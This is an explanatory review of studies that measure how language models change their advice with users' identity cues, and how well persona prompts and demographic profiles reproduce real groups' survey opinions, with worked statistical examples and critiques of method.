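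The best test of language's effect compares prompts that all state the country. In the local language, Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice was 0.14 points less individualist than in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, which was not significant. These differences are small, and the evidence for them is weak because the lowest p-value was 0.017 and the usual correction for three tests requires one below about 0.0167. Stating the country had a larger effect, making every model's advice less individualist, but the baseline for that comparison included only the United States.

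Jeripity Venkata's audit compared the advice with each country's responses to the World Values Survey, rather than assuming that everyone should get the same answer. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey responses. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist, perhaps because the models reproduce an old stereotype of Japanese society.

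This standard has two problems. A score for advice and an average survey answer are different quantities, even when both use a scale from 1 to 5. A national average also may not fit the person asking, such as an Indian woman who wants to keep her job after marrying and holds a minority view in her country.

### Names in ChatGPT

Nearly all of these audits send requests directly to a model. In a product such as ChatGPT, the company's hidden instructions and filters also affect the answers. OpenAI could study the product itself, and it chose names as the cue because users often supply them, for instance when asking for help with an email. ChatGPT can also remember a name in later conversations unless the user turns memory off.

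OpenAI's researchers measured how knowing a user's name affected ChatGPT's responses to otherwise identical requests. They found several subtle but systematic differences between groups. Because OpenAI wants ChatGPT to adapt to users' preferences, it looked for differences that reflected harmful stereotypes rather than treating every difference as a fault. This standard is more lenient than requiring identical answers, and it depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a stereotype. The study shows how ChatGPT responds to names, but a user's dialect or earlier conversation might have quite different effects.

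### Four cues for the same groups

An audit usually signals the user's identity with one type of cue and draws a conclusion about a group, which is valid only if the cues are interchangeable. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They started with 501 of Kearney and colleagues' questions about health care, salaries and law, and expanded them to 14,440 by varying details such as the city or the wording. They signalled the user's race and gender in several ways.

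- *Names.* A note in the model's memory gave the user's name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three published lists, with 50 names for each combination of race and gender.
- *Dialect.* GPT-5 nano translated the request into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".
- *Earlier conversation.* A real conversation by an American participant in PRISM or Community Alignment came before the request.
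- *Labels.* A note in the model's memory stated the group, such as "User is a Black male".

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. Each answer had to be yes, no or a salary given as a single number.

To compare two cues, Tonneau and colleagues first took a model's average answer to each prompt with a cue and subtracted its average answer to the same prompt with no cue. This gave each cue a list of shifts, one per prompt. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the shifts rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Here is an invented example with four salary questions.

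| | Black names | White names | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | +$2,000 | +$3,000 | +$1,000 |
| Nurse | −$1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Accountant | +$3,000 | +$4,000 | +$1,000 |
| Teacher | $0 | +$1,000 | −$2,000 |

The correlation between Black and White names is 1, because both have the largest effect on the accountant's salary and the smallest on the nurse's. The correlation between Black names and the dialect is only 0.65, although both are supposed to signal a Black user.

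Tonneau and colleagues calculated each correlation separately for each model, then averaged the results after converting them with

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

where r is the correlation. They converted the average back to a correlation at the end. This method, Fisher's z transformation, allows for the fact that a step from 0.98 to 0.99 is a much bigger change than one from 0.50 to 0.51.

| What they compared | Average correlation |
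|---|---|
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |
| Same race, different types of cue | 0.66 |
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversations and other types of cue | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |

The type of cue, such as a name, a label or a dialect, affected the pattern of shifts in a model's answers much more than the race it was meant to signal. The squared correlation, which measures how much of the variation in one set of shifts a straight line could predict from another, was about 96% between Black and White users with the same type of cue, but only 44% within the same race with different types. If a model had one way of treating Black users, all three types of cue should shift its answers similarly, and cues for White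 users should produce a different pattern.

A correlation measures whether shifts follow the same pattern and is unaffected by a constant gap, so these correlations do not show that the models treat Black and White users equally. In the invented example, the correlation is perfect even though White names always produce a recommendation $1,000 higher than Black names.

Some of the contrast may also come from the format of the cues. Any name adds a note to the prompt, and any earlier conversation makes it much longer. If these additions alone change the answers, Black and White cues of the same type will correlate highly regardless of how race affects the answers. Names and labels may correlate fairly well because both appear as notes in the model's memory.

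Random variation probably also makes the figure for dialect too low, because it affects the dialect shifts more and lowers their correlation with the others. The average for Black names covers 100 names from each list, while the average for dialect comes from one translation of each request, which each model answered at most three times. These problems make 0.98 and 0.66 poor measures of how much race affects a model's answers. They also support the main conclusion, since an auditor who uses a single cue can't tell an effect of the cue's format from an effect of race.

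### When the direction of bias reverses

To measure gaps between groups, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. They tested three subjects on three models. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue gave a ratio clearly above 1 while another gave a ratio clearly below it. The same was true for gender in eight of nine. In salary advice, the direction of both the race and gender gaps depended on the cue in all three models.

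They then used the direction that most cues gave in each combination as the reference. The result of a study with only one cue would have differed from this majority direction 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. These are rates of disagreement, not error, because the majority may be wrong. Results from names rarely differed from the majority. Results from dialect did so in six of the nine combinations for race, and those from earlier conversations in five.

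OLMo 2 had the largest differences for dialect, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 in the three subjects. These differences are modest, but with millions of prompts, even small departures from 1 are statistically clear. The direction also changed between subjects, so whether the model appears to favour or disadvantage a group depends on the subject tested.

Different identity cues may produce different results because models do not always recognise the group a cue signals. In a separate test, Tonneau and colleagues had each model guess the user's race from the same prompts, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often each model identified Black users correctly.

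| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo 2 recognised 65.1% of Black users from labels but almost none from the other cues. It never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of any other model. The wording of a request can therefore change an answer even when the model shows no sign of having identified the user's race. The guesses are imperfect evidence, because they may not reflect everything that influences a model's other answers.

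The cues also changed the text's estimated school grade level, which earlier conversations raised and dialect lowered. Grade level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and subject, and the model's guess about the user's race did so in seven. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, a guess that the user was Black rather than White was associated with a difference of $1,239, compared with $238 for the race the cue was meant to signal. This suggests that the guess sometimes matters, but Tonneau and colleagues did not vary it independently of the text, so they could not prove that it caused the difference. Most of the variation in the answers remained unexplained.

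The study covers only Americans, two races, two genders and very short answers. Tonneau and colleagues cite other recent studies whose results also varied with the cue used, including when models wrote longer replies, so the short format is unlikely to be the cause of the variation.

### Effects of a cue and effects of a group

Each audit still supports a conclusion about the cue it used. Researchers who want to draw a conclusion about the group also need to know how often members of different groups give that cue. Suppose a model recommends $1,000 less when a request is in African American English, and that 30% of Black users and 1% of White users write to it in that dialect. Dialect would then lower the average recommendation by $300 for Black users and $10 for White users, a gap of $290 between the groups. But the full $1,000 reduction would apply to everyone who writes in the dialect,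 including the White users, and Black users who write in Standard American English would lose nothing because of dialect.

Summarising the result as "the model treats Black users worse" would hide most of this. It suggests that every Black user is treated worse because of a characteristic they all share, when the cause in this example is a way of writing that most Black users do not use. The summary turns a difference in averages into a statement about a kind of person, even though it does not mention a fixed nature.

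Hofmann and colleagues found that dialect affected the models' responses, with stronger stereotypes for texts that had more features of African American English. Further tests suggested that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing did not explain this. The stereotypes resemble old ones about African Americans, which makes a link with race very plausible. But naming the group produced flattering adjectives, so the claim that "GPT-4 has a negative view of Black people" fits its responses to dialect but not its responses to the group's name.

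The study of less educated users shows the effects of giving a model a written biography of the user. Its findings would apply to real users if a product stored similar descriptions of them, and developers sometimes do give models a full user profile so that the models will adapt. The findings are weaker evidence of how models treat a person with little schooling who only types a question.

Kearney and colleagues' method comes closest to estimating what members of a group experience, because the conversations contain the cues real people happened to give. This mix of cues also makes it the least useful method for identifying causes. A gap between the answers women and men receive might come from topics, tone or stated identity, and it might disappear among users who talk about other things.

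The finding that models recommend lower salaries to women has better support than most of these findings, since Born and colleagues found it with stated gender as well as with names. But Kearney and colleagues found that Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women when the gender cue came from an earlier conversation, and Tonneau and colleagues found cues that reversed the gender gap in all three models. The studies also used different questions and models, so the choice of cue may not fully explain why their results differ. The evidence supports the narrower claim that several models recommend lower salaries when a user states that she is a woman or has a typically female name.

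Tonneau and colleagues recommend that audits use several cues that people actually give, report the result for each, and check what else each cue changes. This would make general claims about groups harder to support, but it would also reveal problems that a single average hides. For example, a product could pass an audit based on names and still respond badly to a dialect.

A user who gets worse advice because they write in African American English is harmed whether or not the model has linked the dialect to race. Most speakers of the dialect are Black, so most of the people harmed will be too. A developer can test for the problem and fix it without guessing any user's race, by comparing answers to the same request written in African American English and in Standard American English.

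## Models answering as members of a group

People who use persona prompting want the model's answers to change, unlike researchers who run audits, who look for changes nobody asked for. For example, a researcher might tell a model to speak as a Black woman living in America and then ask about immigration, hoping for the kind of reply such a woman would give.

### Why people simulate survey respondents

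The main reason for having models answer as members of a group is cost. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* notes that polls have become more expensive as fewer people respond to them, whereas *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) reports generating 5,441 synthetic responses in an hour for 70 cents. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* describes companies that now ask AI what people would think instead of asking people. Wang and colleagues mention other uses, such as trying out a study before running it or sparing participants distressing material.

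*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) calls a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues the most influential early work. They gave GPT-3 detailed backstories based on real survey respondents and called the method silicon sampling. Their results were encouraging, but later results have varied, and a table of such research in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) includes positive, mixed and negative findings.

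Simulated answers can match a whole population well and its subgroups badly. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes the company's first test, in which simulated answers to common political questions came within four percentage points of the human results overall. Within subgroups the average error was ten points, and it reached 30 points in the smallest ones. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Some of the error also comes from the human samples. If a subgroup has only 50 respondents and opinion is evenly split, chance alone will put the human figure about six points off on average.

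Model responses are also cheap enough that researchers can collect very large samples, which can make a result look more certain than it is. With 5,441 randomly chosen people, the standard error of a percentage is at most 0.7 points. A model whose answers are ten points off will still be ten points off after a million responses.

### Members, imitators and models

Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with two kinds of human answers. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to, such as a White person answering as a Black person might. If a model's answers resemble the imitations more than the members' own answers, it misportrays the group.

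The study had 3,200 American participants and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. In the summer of 2023, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. They collected 100 answers per question from each group and from each model playing a member of it. Unlike most earlier researchers, they let participants and models answer in free text, and they chose questions for which identity might matter.

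- One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society.
- Two asked for political opinions. For each type of identity, Wang and colleagues chose the two topics, out of seven, on which a large election survey showed the clearest differences.
- Three asked for a judgement of a text, such as whether a message is toxic. Only the race and gender groups answered these.
- Three tested whether personas make a model's answers more varied, for example when it lists the possible harms of a new app.

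To compare the answers, Wang and colleagues used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For every model answer, they found the nearest answer by a member and the nearest imitation. For example, if a model playing a person with impaired vision wrote an answer that was 0.20 from the nearest one by a person with impaired vision and 0.15 from the nearest one by a sighted imitator, its answer would be closer to the imitation. They averaged each of the two distances over all 100 answers and tested whether the difference between the averages was larger than chance would explain. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, based on shared words, average distances and ratings on a five-point scale.

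The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations. Four models and six measures make 24 comparisons for each question.

| Persona | Life as a member of the group | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On political opinions, the count was also just over half for Generation Z (27 of 48) and for women (26 of 48). Counts this close to half show only a tendency. The six measures all describe the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is not 23 separate confirmations.

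Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the fact that authors seldom state their race or gender in training text, which gives a model little chance to learn how members of a group write. Text that contains a phrase such as "the Asian person" is often about the group and may well be by an outsider. Naming the group in a prompt therefore brings up what people say about it. This would explain why White personas did so badly on the question about their lives, since White Americans rarely mention being White and the remarks about it come from other people. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

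The instructions may explain some of the resemblance. The model and the imitators both had to play a role, which encourages them to mention the group's best-known feature, while members only had to answer the question. For example, when GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border, as a sighted participant trying to sound convincing might.

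This is still a serious fault in a simulated respondent, because outsiders can be wrong about what a group wants. Wang and colleagues give the example of autistic people, who have asked for accommodations and less stigma, while relatives and carers who spoke for them often advocated medical treatment instead.

There was no sign of misportrayal in judgements of toxicity. People of different races gave similar answers, as did the models' personas, so there was almost no group difference to misportray. This agrees with the rating studies in which raters' characteristics predicted little about their judgements. Wang and colleagues consider persona prompting less harmful for such tasks, but there is also less reason to name a group in the prompt when it makes so little difference to the answers.

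### Flattening within groups

All four models gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. When answering as non-binary people, models often wrote about the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. One human participant instead described using both he/him and they/them, and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

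The ratings may exaggerate how much less the models' answers varied than people's. People rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated all the models' answers and may have used fewer points on the scale than people would. But the models' answers also varied less in wording and meaning, and those measures did not depend on the ratings.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way training rewards a model for producing the likeliest text. This needs a qualification. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose 60% of texts continue with one opinion and 40% with another. A model that gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average penalty of

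−0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.67

A model that gives the more common opinion a probability of 99% has an average penalty of 1.85. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for reproducing the mixture of opinions in its training text rather than always choosing the most common one.

Preference training is a more likely cause of near-unanimous answers, since a model that only maximises its reward will always give the majority's favourite answer. Wang and colleagues also suspect it is the cause in the GPT models. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Wizard Vicuna's answers also varied less than people's, although its developers had removed moralising examples from its training data. The training text may describe some groups in only a few ways, and a model that reproduced it perfectly would do the same.

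Models portray some groups as more uniform than others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had ChatGPT write texts about Americans of different races and genders. Its texts about African Americans, about Asian Americans and about Hispanic Americans were each more alike than its texts about White Americans. Texts about women were also slightly more alike than texts about men.

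### Names, temperature and other personas

Wang and colleagues tried a different remedy for each problem. To reduce misportrayal, they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because people attach their name to what they write far more often than their race. For Black men and women, this often moved the models' answers closer to those of actual group members, but a gap remained. Exceptions included Llama 2's answers as Black men, and names helped less with White personas. Names also cannot show that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, so the method cannot help with two of the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

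To reduce flattening, they raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 1.4 changes them to about 81%, 16% and 3%. At 1.4, GPT-4's answers became incoherent. They contained more unusual words than people's answers but were still less varied by the other three measures. Temperature affects every token, so raising it makes bad grammar and nonsense words more likely along with unusual opinions.

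For tasks that only need varied answers, Wang and colleagues replaced demographic personas with ones based on political leanings, Myers-Briggs personality types, star signs, or short invented biographies that mentioned details such as a cat named George. In every model, at least one of these alternatives produced at least as much variety as race, gender, age or disability did. The biographies usually produced the most variety, partly because the answers repeated details from them. The test measured only variety, so it does not show that the answers resembled those of real people. Star signs can therefore help extend a list of possible problems, but they are unsuitable for estimating public opinion.

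Wang and colleagues recommend such alternatives because they regard demographic personas as essentialising. A prompt that states only a person's race and gender treats these as what determines the answer. GPT-4 replied to a friend's social media post with openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis" when answering as a Black woman, and "Hey buddy" and "Hey mate" when answering as a White man. These greetings are stereotypes about how people talk, and do not by themselves present the group as having a fixed nature. GPT-4's answer on immigration is closer to essentialism in the strict sense, because it explained a political outlook by the persona's disability, but this is a single example, and the prompt had asked for that perspective.

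### What newer models do

Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would have the same problems as long as developers trained them in the same way. Recent studies confirm that persona prompting still misrepresents groups, but they use survey answers instead of free text, so they do not repeat the comparison with human imitators.

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a large test of digital twins, which are simulated versions of particular people (Smith et al., 2026). A twin uses a person's profile to answer in that person's place, whereas a chatbot uses a profile to adapt to its user. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the synthetic respondents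 tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal.

The Pew Research Center had already described similar findings from earlier research, namely that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Pew is a polling organisation that regards speaking to people as essential to its work, so it is not a neutral judge of AI substitutes. But other researchers have found much the same. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) concludes that twins capture some relative differences between individuals but not the distinctive judgements of specific people. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes an attempt to build the best possible simulation, which reproduced the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political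 questions but failed on almost everything else.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, told three leading models to answer as members of different demographic groups and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The groups differed in sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and the questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models' answers were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group.

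A model answering as members of different groups can correctly predict which group agrees more with a statement and still estimate the level of agreement badly. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B agree, and the groups are equally large, so the average is 50%. Using the average as the estimate for both groups gives an error of 10 percentage points for each. A model that estimates 75% for A and 25% for B is off by 15 points for each. In a balanced example like this one, exaggerating the gap more than twofold produces larger errors than ignoring it.

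The comparison is demanding because it uses the real survey average, which someone simulating a survey instead of running one doesn't have. A model that gives 80% for A and 60% for B will also lose to the average, even though it reproduces the gap exactly. Losing therefore doesn't prove that a model is wrong about how groups differ. Ratto's other results are better evidence of such errors. The models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

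Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These are largely the same groups whose opinions models match worst without a persona. Telling a model to speak for such a group evidently does not correct the mismatch.

### Exaggeration and compression

The same behaviour can lead a model to understate the variation within a group and exaggerate the group's difference from others. In the invented example below, a model gives each group's most common answer 95% of the time.

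| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, real people | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Question 1, model | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| Question 2, real people | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Question 2, model | 95% | 95% | none |

The model understates the variation within both groups on both questions. On the first question, two real members of the same group have a 52% chance of giving the same answer, while two simulated members have a chance of about 90%. Because the two groups' majorities are on opposite sides of this question, the model makes a modest difference between the groups look like a near-total division. On the second question, both majorities agree with the statement, so the gap between the groups disappears in the simulated answers.

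Ratto found that models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, as one would expect from this habit. A tendency to give socially acceptable answers could also make models understate differences. *Random Silicon Sampling* reported that its model tended to give harmless responses to sensitive questions. If a model avoids an unpopular answer whichever group it plays, groups that really differ on that answer will look the same.

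These explanations lead to different predictions. If models give each group's most common answer, they should understate differences between groups wherever the majorities agree, even on harmless subjects such as which apps people use. If models avoid unacceptable answers, they should understate differences mainly on sensitive questions, including those on which the majorities disagree. Both explanations could be true, but neither explains why models also rank the groups in the wrong order.

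Understating differences between groups can do as much damage as exaggerating them. On some questions in Ratto's study, models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience. A health department that relied on such answers might conclude that poorer people can see a doctor as easily as anyone else.

### The wording of the persona

The distortion depends partly on how the prompt introduces the group. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed prompts from 47 papers and identified three common formats. A prompt can assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask the model to think of such a person, or present the details as an interview that the model continues. The prompt can also signal the group with an ordinary description, a survey-style label such as "a person of gender 'female'", or a title and surname such as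 Ms. Garcia. They combined these into nine types of prompt and tested them on five open models.

The models wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies for 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. Lutz and colleagues counted the words that were significantly more common for a group than for White or male personas, and measured how much the texts varied in meaning. Texts for non-binary personas had the most such words and varied the least. Texts for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also scored worse than those for other racial and ethnic groups. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for the other groups.

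A distinctive word is not necessarily a stereotype, since real people sometimes mention their background when they describe themselves. This part of the study had no human texts for comparison, so Lutz and colleagues argue from earlier research that race and gender alone seldom distinguish people's self-descriptions. They conclude that a model that separates groups mainly by these attributes risks essentialising those groups.

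In a second task, which did have human data for comparison, the models answered 100 Pew survey questions. Interview-style prompts and names brought the models' answers closer to those of real groups and reduced the differences in accuracy between groups. They also made the models' self-descriptions less stereotyped. The smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, simulated groups best, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did worse, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute for respondents.

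The advantage of names agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings, but it may not come from models knowing the groups better. Tonneau and colleagues showed that models often fail to recognise a person's race from a name. A model that does not recognise the group will give an answer closer to its usual one, which can be more accurate than a stereotype, just as the survey average was more accurate than the group answers in Ratto's study.

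*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* reports that small changes in wording altered the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt produced significantly different results over three months. A company can update its model at any time, and researchers who used the old version may then be unable to reproduce their findings.

### What a model knows and what it uses

A model might answer badly for a group because it has never learned how the group differs from others, or because it has learned this but doesn't use it. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tried to tell these two causes apart by examining the internals of Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023.

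As a model reads a prompt, each of its parts computes a list of numbers that later parts use to produce the answer. Robbani gave Mistral descriptions of 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29 or Asian Hindus, and recorded these numbers at 1,089 places in the model. For every pair of groups with the same two types of attribute, Robbani then calculated both the average Wasserstein distance between the groups' real answers to Pew questions and the distance between the model's numbers for the two groups.

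If the model has learned how groups relate to each other, pairs of groups that disagree strongly in real life should also be far apart inside the model. For example, if young Democrats differ a little from old Democrats and a great deal from young Republicans, the model's numbers for young Democrats should be closer to those for old Democrats than to those for young Republicans. Robbani measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the real-life distances and the model's distances put all pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

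Searching more than a thousand places for the highest correlation will turn up a fairly high one by luck. With random data, the highest correlation could reach 0.34 to 0.46. Robbani therefore chose the best place using part of the data and measured the correlation on the rest, in two different ways.

| Attributes that define the groups | Correlation at the best place |
|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 |
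| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and political ideology | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 |

Mistral had learned a lot about how opinions vary with age, party, education and income, but much less about combinations of race and religion. Some of this result could reflect the labels themselves, since similar groups often have similar names. Robbani used a separate language model to measure how similar the labels were, then removed the effect of that similarity. At one place in the model that performed fairly well for all the groups, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.59, except for race and religion, where the result was no longer significant.

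The model hardly used this information when it answered. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt with another changed its predicted answers by less than 2% of their error, so a prediction that was 20 points off would move by less than 0.4 points. These changes did not reliably move predictions towards the new group's real opinion. Robbani also copied internal numbers from one group's prompt into another's to see where they affected the answer. The clearest effect was for one of the types of group that the model represented least faithfully.

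Robbani then trained a simple statistical model to predict a group's real answers from the numbers at one place inside Mistral. This model's predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than Mistral's own answers, but they showed almost nothing about which groups agreed more with a given statement. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge about groups. The statistical model was trained on the real answers of other groups, so its predictions may have been closer mainly because they reflected how Americans in general answer.

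The results suggest that Mistral has rough information about which groups tend to agree but mostly does not use it. It also seems to lack the detail needed to predict how a particular group will answer a particular question. A second family of small models also had rough information about which groups agree, though larger models may differ.

How accurately a model seems to represent a group also depends on how researchers prompt it. They can have it answer as many different members of the group and count the answers, or ask it once for the percentage of the group that would choose each option. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites research in which asking for percentages gave more accurate results than having a model produce 30 sample answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines cases in which a model's token probabilities favour a different answer from the percentages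 it states for the same group.

Mistral's answers barely changed with the group, while the synthetic respondents in Smith and colleagues' Pew study differed too much between groups. Making a model respond more strongly to identity might help with the first problem, but it would make the second worse.

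## Adapting answers to a user's demographic profile

Developers also use demographic profiles to adapt a chatbot's answers to its user. In theory, telling a model that its user is 57 and works in an office should improve its answers. This is plausible for pension advice, which depends on age. On questions of value, a profile helps only to the extent that people with the same attributes want similar things.

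Zhong and colleagues tested whether profiles help models match individuals' values. They selected 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and 55 of the survey's questions, five from each of eleven topics. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions.

- *No information.* The prompt asked for the model's general perspective, so Zhong and colleagues compared every respondent with the same set of answers.
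- *Profile.* The prompt listed attributes such as the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status, and told the model to tailor its answer to this user.
- *Dialogue.* The model first read a conversation about careers or investments in which the same attributes came up, then answered from the user's perspective.

The alignment score in this study is the correlation between a person's 55 answers and the model's, averaged over the 1,000 people. The homogenisation rate measures how often the model's answers are more typical of a person's group than the person's own answers are. The dialogue columns average the results for the two conversation topics.

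| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Alignment, dialogue | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
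| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Demographic profiles raised alignment for five of the seven models. The gain was large only for Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ-32B, which had matched people poorly when given no information about them. Alignment for GPT-5.1, the most recent model in the study, rose from 0.584 to 0.613.

The changes between conditions are more informative than the scores themselves. Some questions have four options and others have ten. Unless researchers convert the answers to a common scale, people and models will both tend to give larger numbers on the ten-option questions, which raises the correlation even if they agree on nothing. The study also measured only how well models predict survey answers, not whether users thought an adapted answer served them better.

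### Measuring homogenisation

To see what profiles did to individual differences, Zhong and colleagues found the median answer to each question within each group, such as all respondents with the same level of education. They counted a person as homogenised if

distance from the model's answers to the group's medians < distance from the person's answers to the group's medians

where the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. Suppose there are two questions and the group's medians are 3 and 3. A person answers 5 and 1, and the model, given this person's profile, answers 4 and 2.

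- The person's distance is √((5 − 3)² + (1 − 3)²) = √8, or 2.83.
- The model's distance is √((4 − 3)² + (2 − 3)²) = √2, or 1.41.

The model is closer to the medians, so this person counts as homogenised. Zhong and colleagues made this comparison for six attributes and averaged the results. Among the five models whose alignment rose, the homogenisation rate was between 55% and 83%.

The measure ignores how far the model's answers are from the person's. In the example, the model correctly predicted that this person would answer above the median on the first question and below it on the second, but its answers were too close to the medians. If it had answered 1 and 5, the opposite of the person's views, its distance from the medians would have been 2.83, the same as the person's. The measure would then have recorded no homogenisation, although these answers would have been four times as far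 from the person's as the model's actual answers were. A low rate of homogenisation is therefore good only if the model's answers are also accurate.

Zhong and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the homogenisation was related to demographics. They shuffled the group labels at random and recalculated the rate, 10,000 times for each model and attribute. After a shuffle, the "graduates", for instance, were an arbitrary set of people. If the real rate was higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, they concluded that the model's answers were drawn towards the person's actual group. The five models whose alignment rose passed this test for all six attributes.

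The test shows that the profiles had an effect, but not that they caused most of the homogenisation. A model that gives everyone moderate answers will be close to the medians of both real and shuffled groups. If GPT-5.1's rate had been around 78% with shuffled labels, its rate of 80.8% with the real labels could still pass the test, although demographics would account for only about three percentage points.

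### Compression without a stereotype

Zhong and colleagues call their finding "alignment by stereotyping" and argue that models gain accuracy by replacing individuals with a group prototype. But someone who knows only a person's group should predict an answer close to the group's average.

When a group's members are spread evenly over five options, always guessing 3 is wrong by 1.2 steps on average, as in the earlier example of midpoint answers. Copying the answer of a randomly chosen member each time preserves the group's variety, but the average error rises by a third, to 1.6 steps. Over 55 questions, always guessing the median would give a homogenisation rate of almost 100%, since hardly anybody matches the median on every question, while copying random members would give a rate of about 50%.

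The study's human baseline is about 50%. To calculate it, Zhong and colleagues repeatedly drew another member of a person's group and checked which of the two was closer to the medians. Two randomly drawn members are equally likely to be closer, so the result will be near 50% whatever the group is like. The models' high rates therefore can't merely reflect how similar real members are, because a model that answered like a random member would score 50% even in a very uniform group. The high rates could still come from sensible guessing, which produces a rate far above 50%.

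The best forecasts also vary less than real answers do. In the simplest statistical model, the spread of the best forecasts equals the spread of people's answers multiplied by the square root of the share of variation that the forecaster's information explains. If a profile explained 10% of the variation, the best forecasts would vary about 32% as much as people's answers. GPT-5.1's answers varied 55% as much as people's within the same group. A reduction of that size does not by itself show that the model relied too much on group averages.

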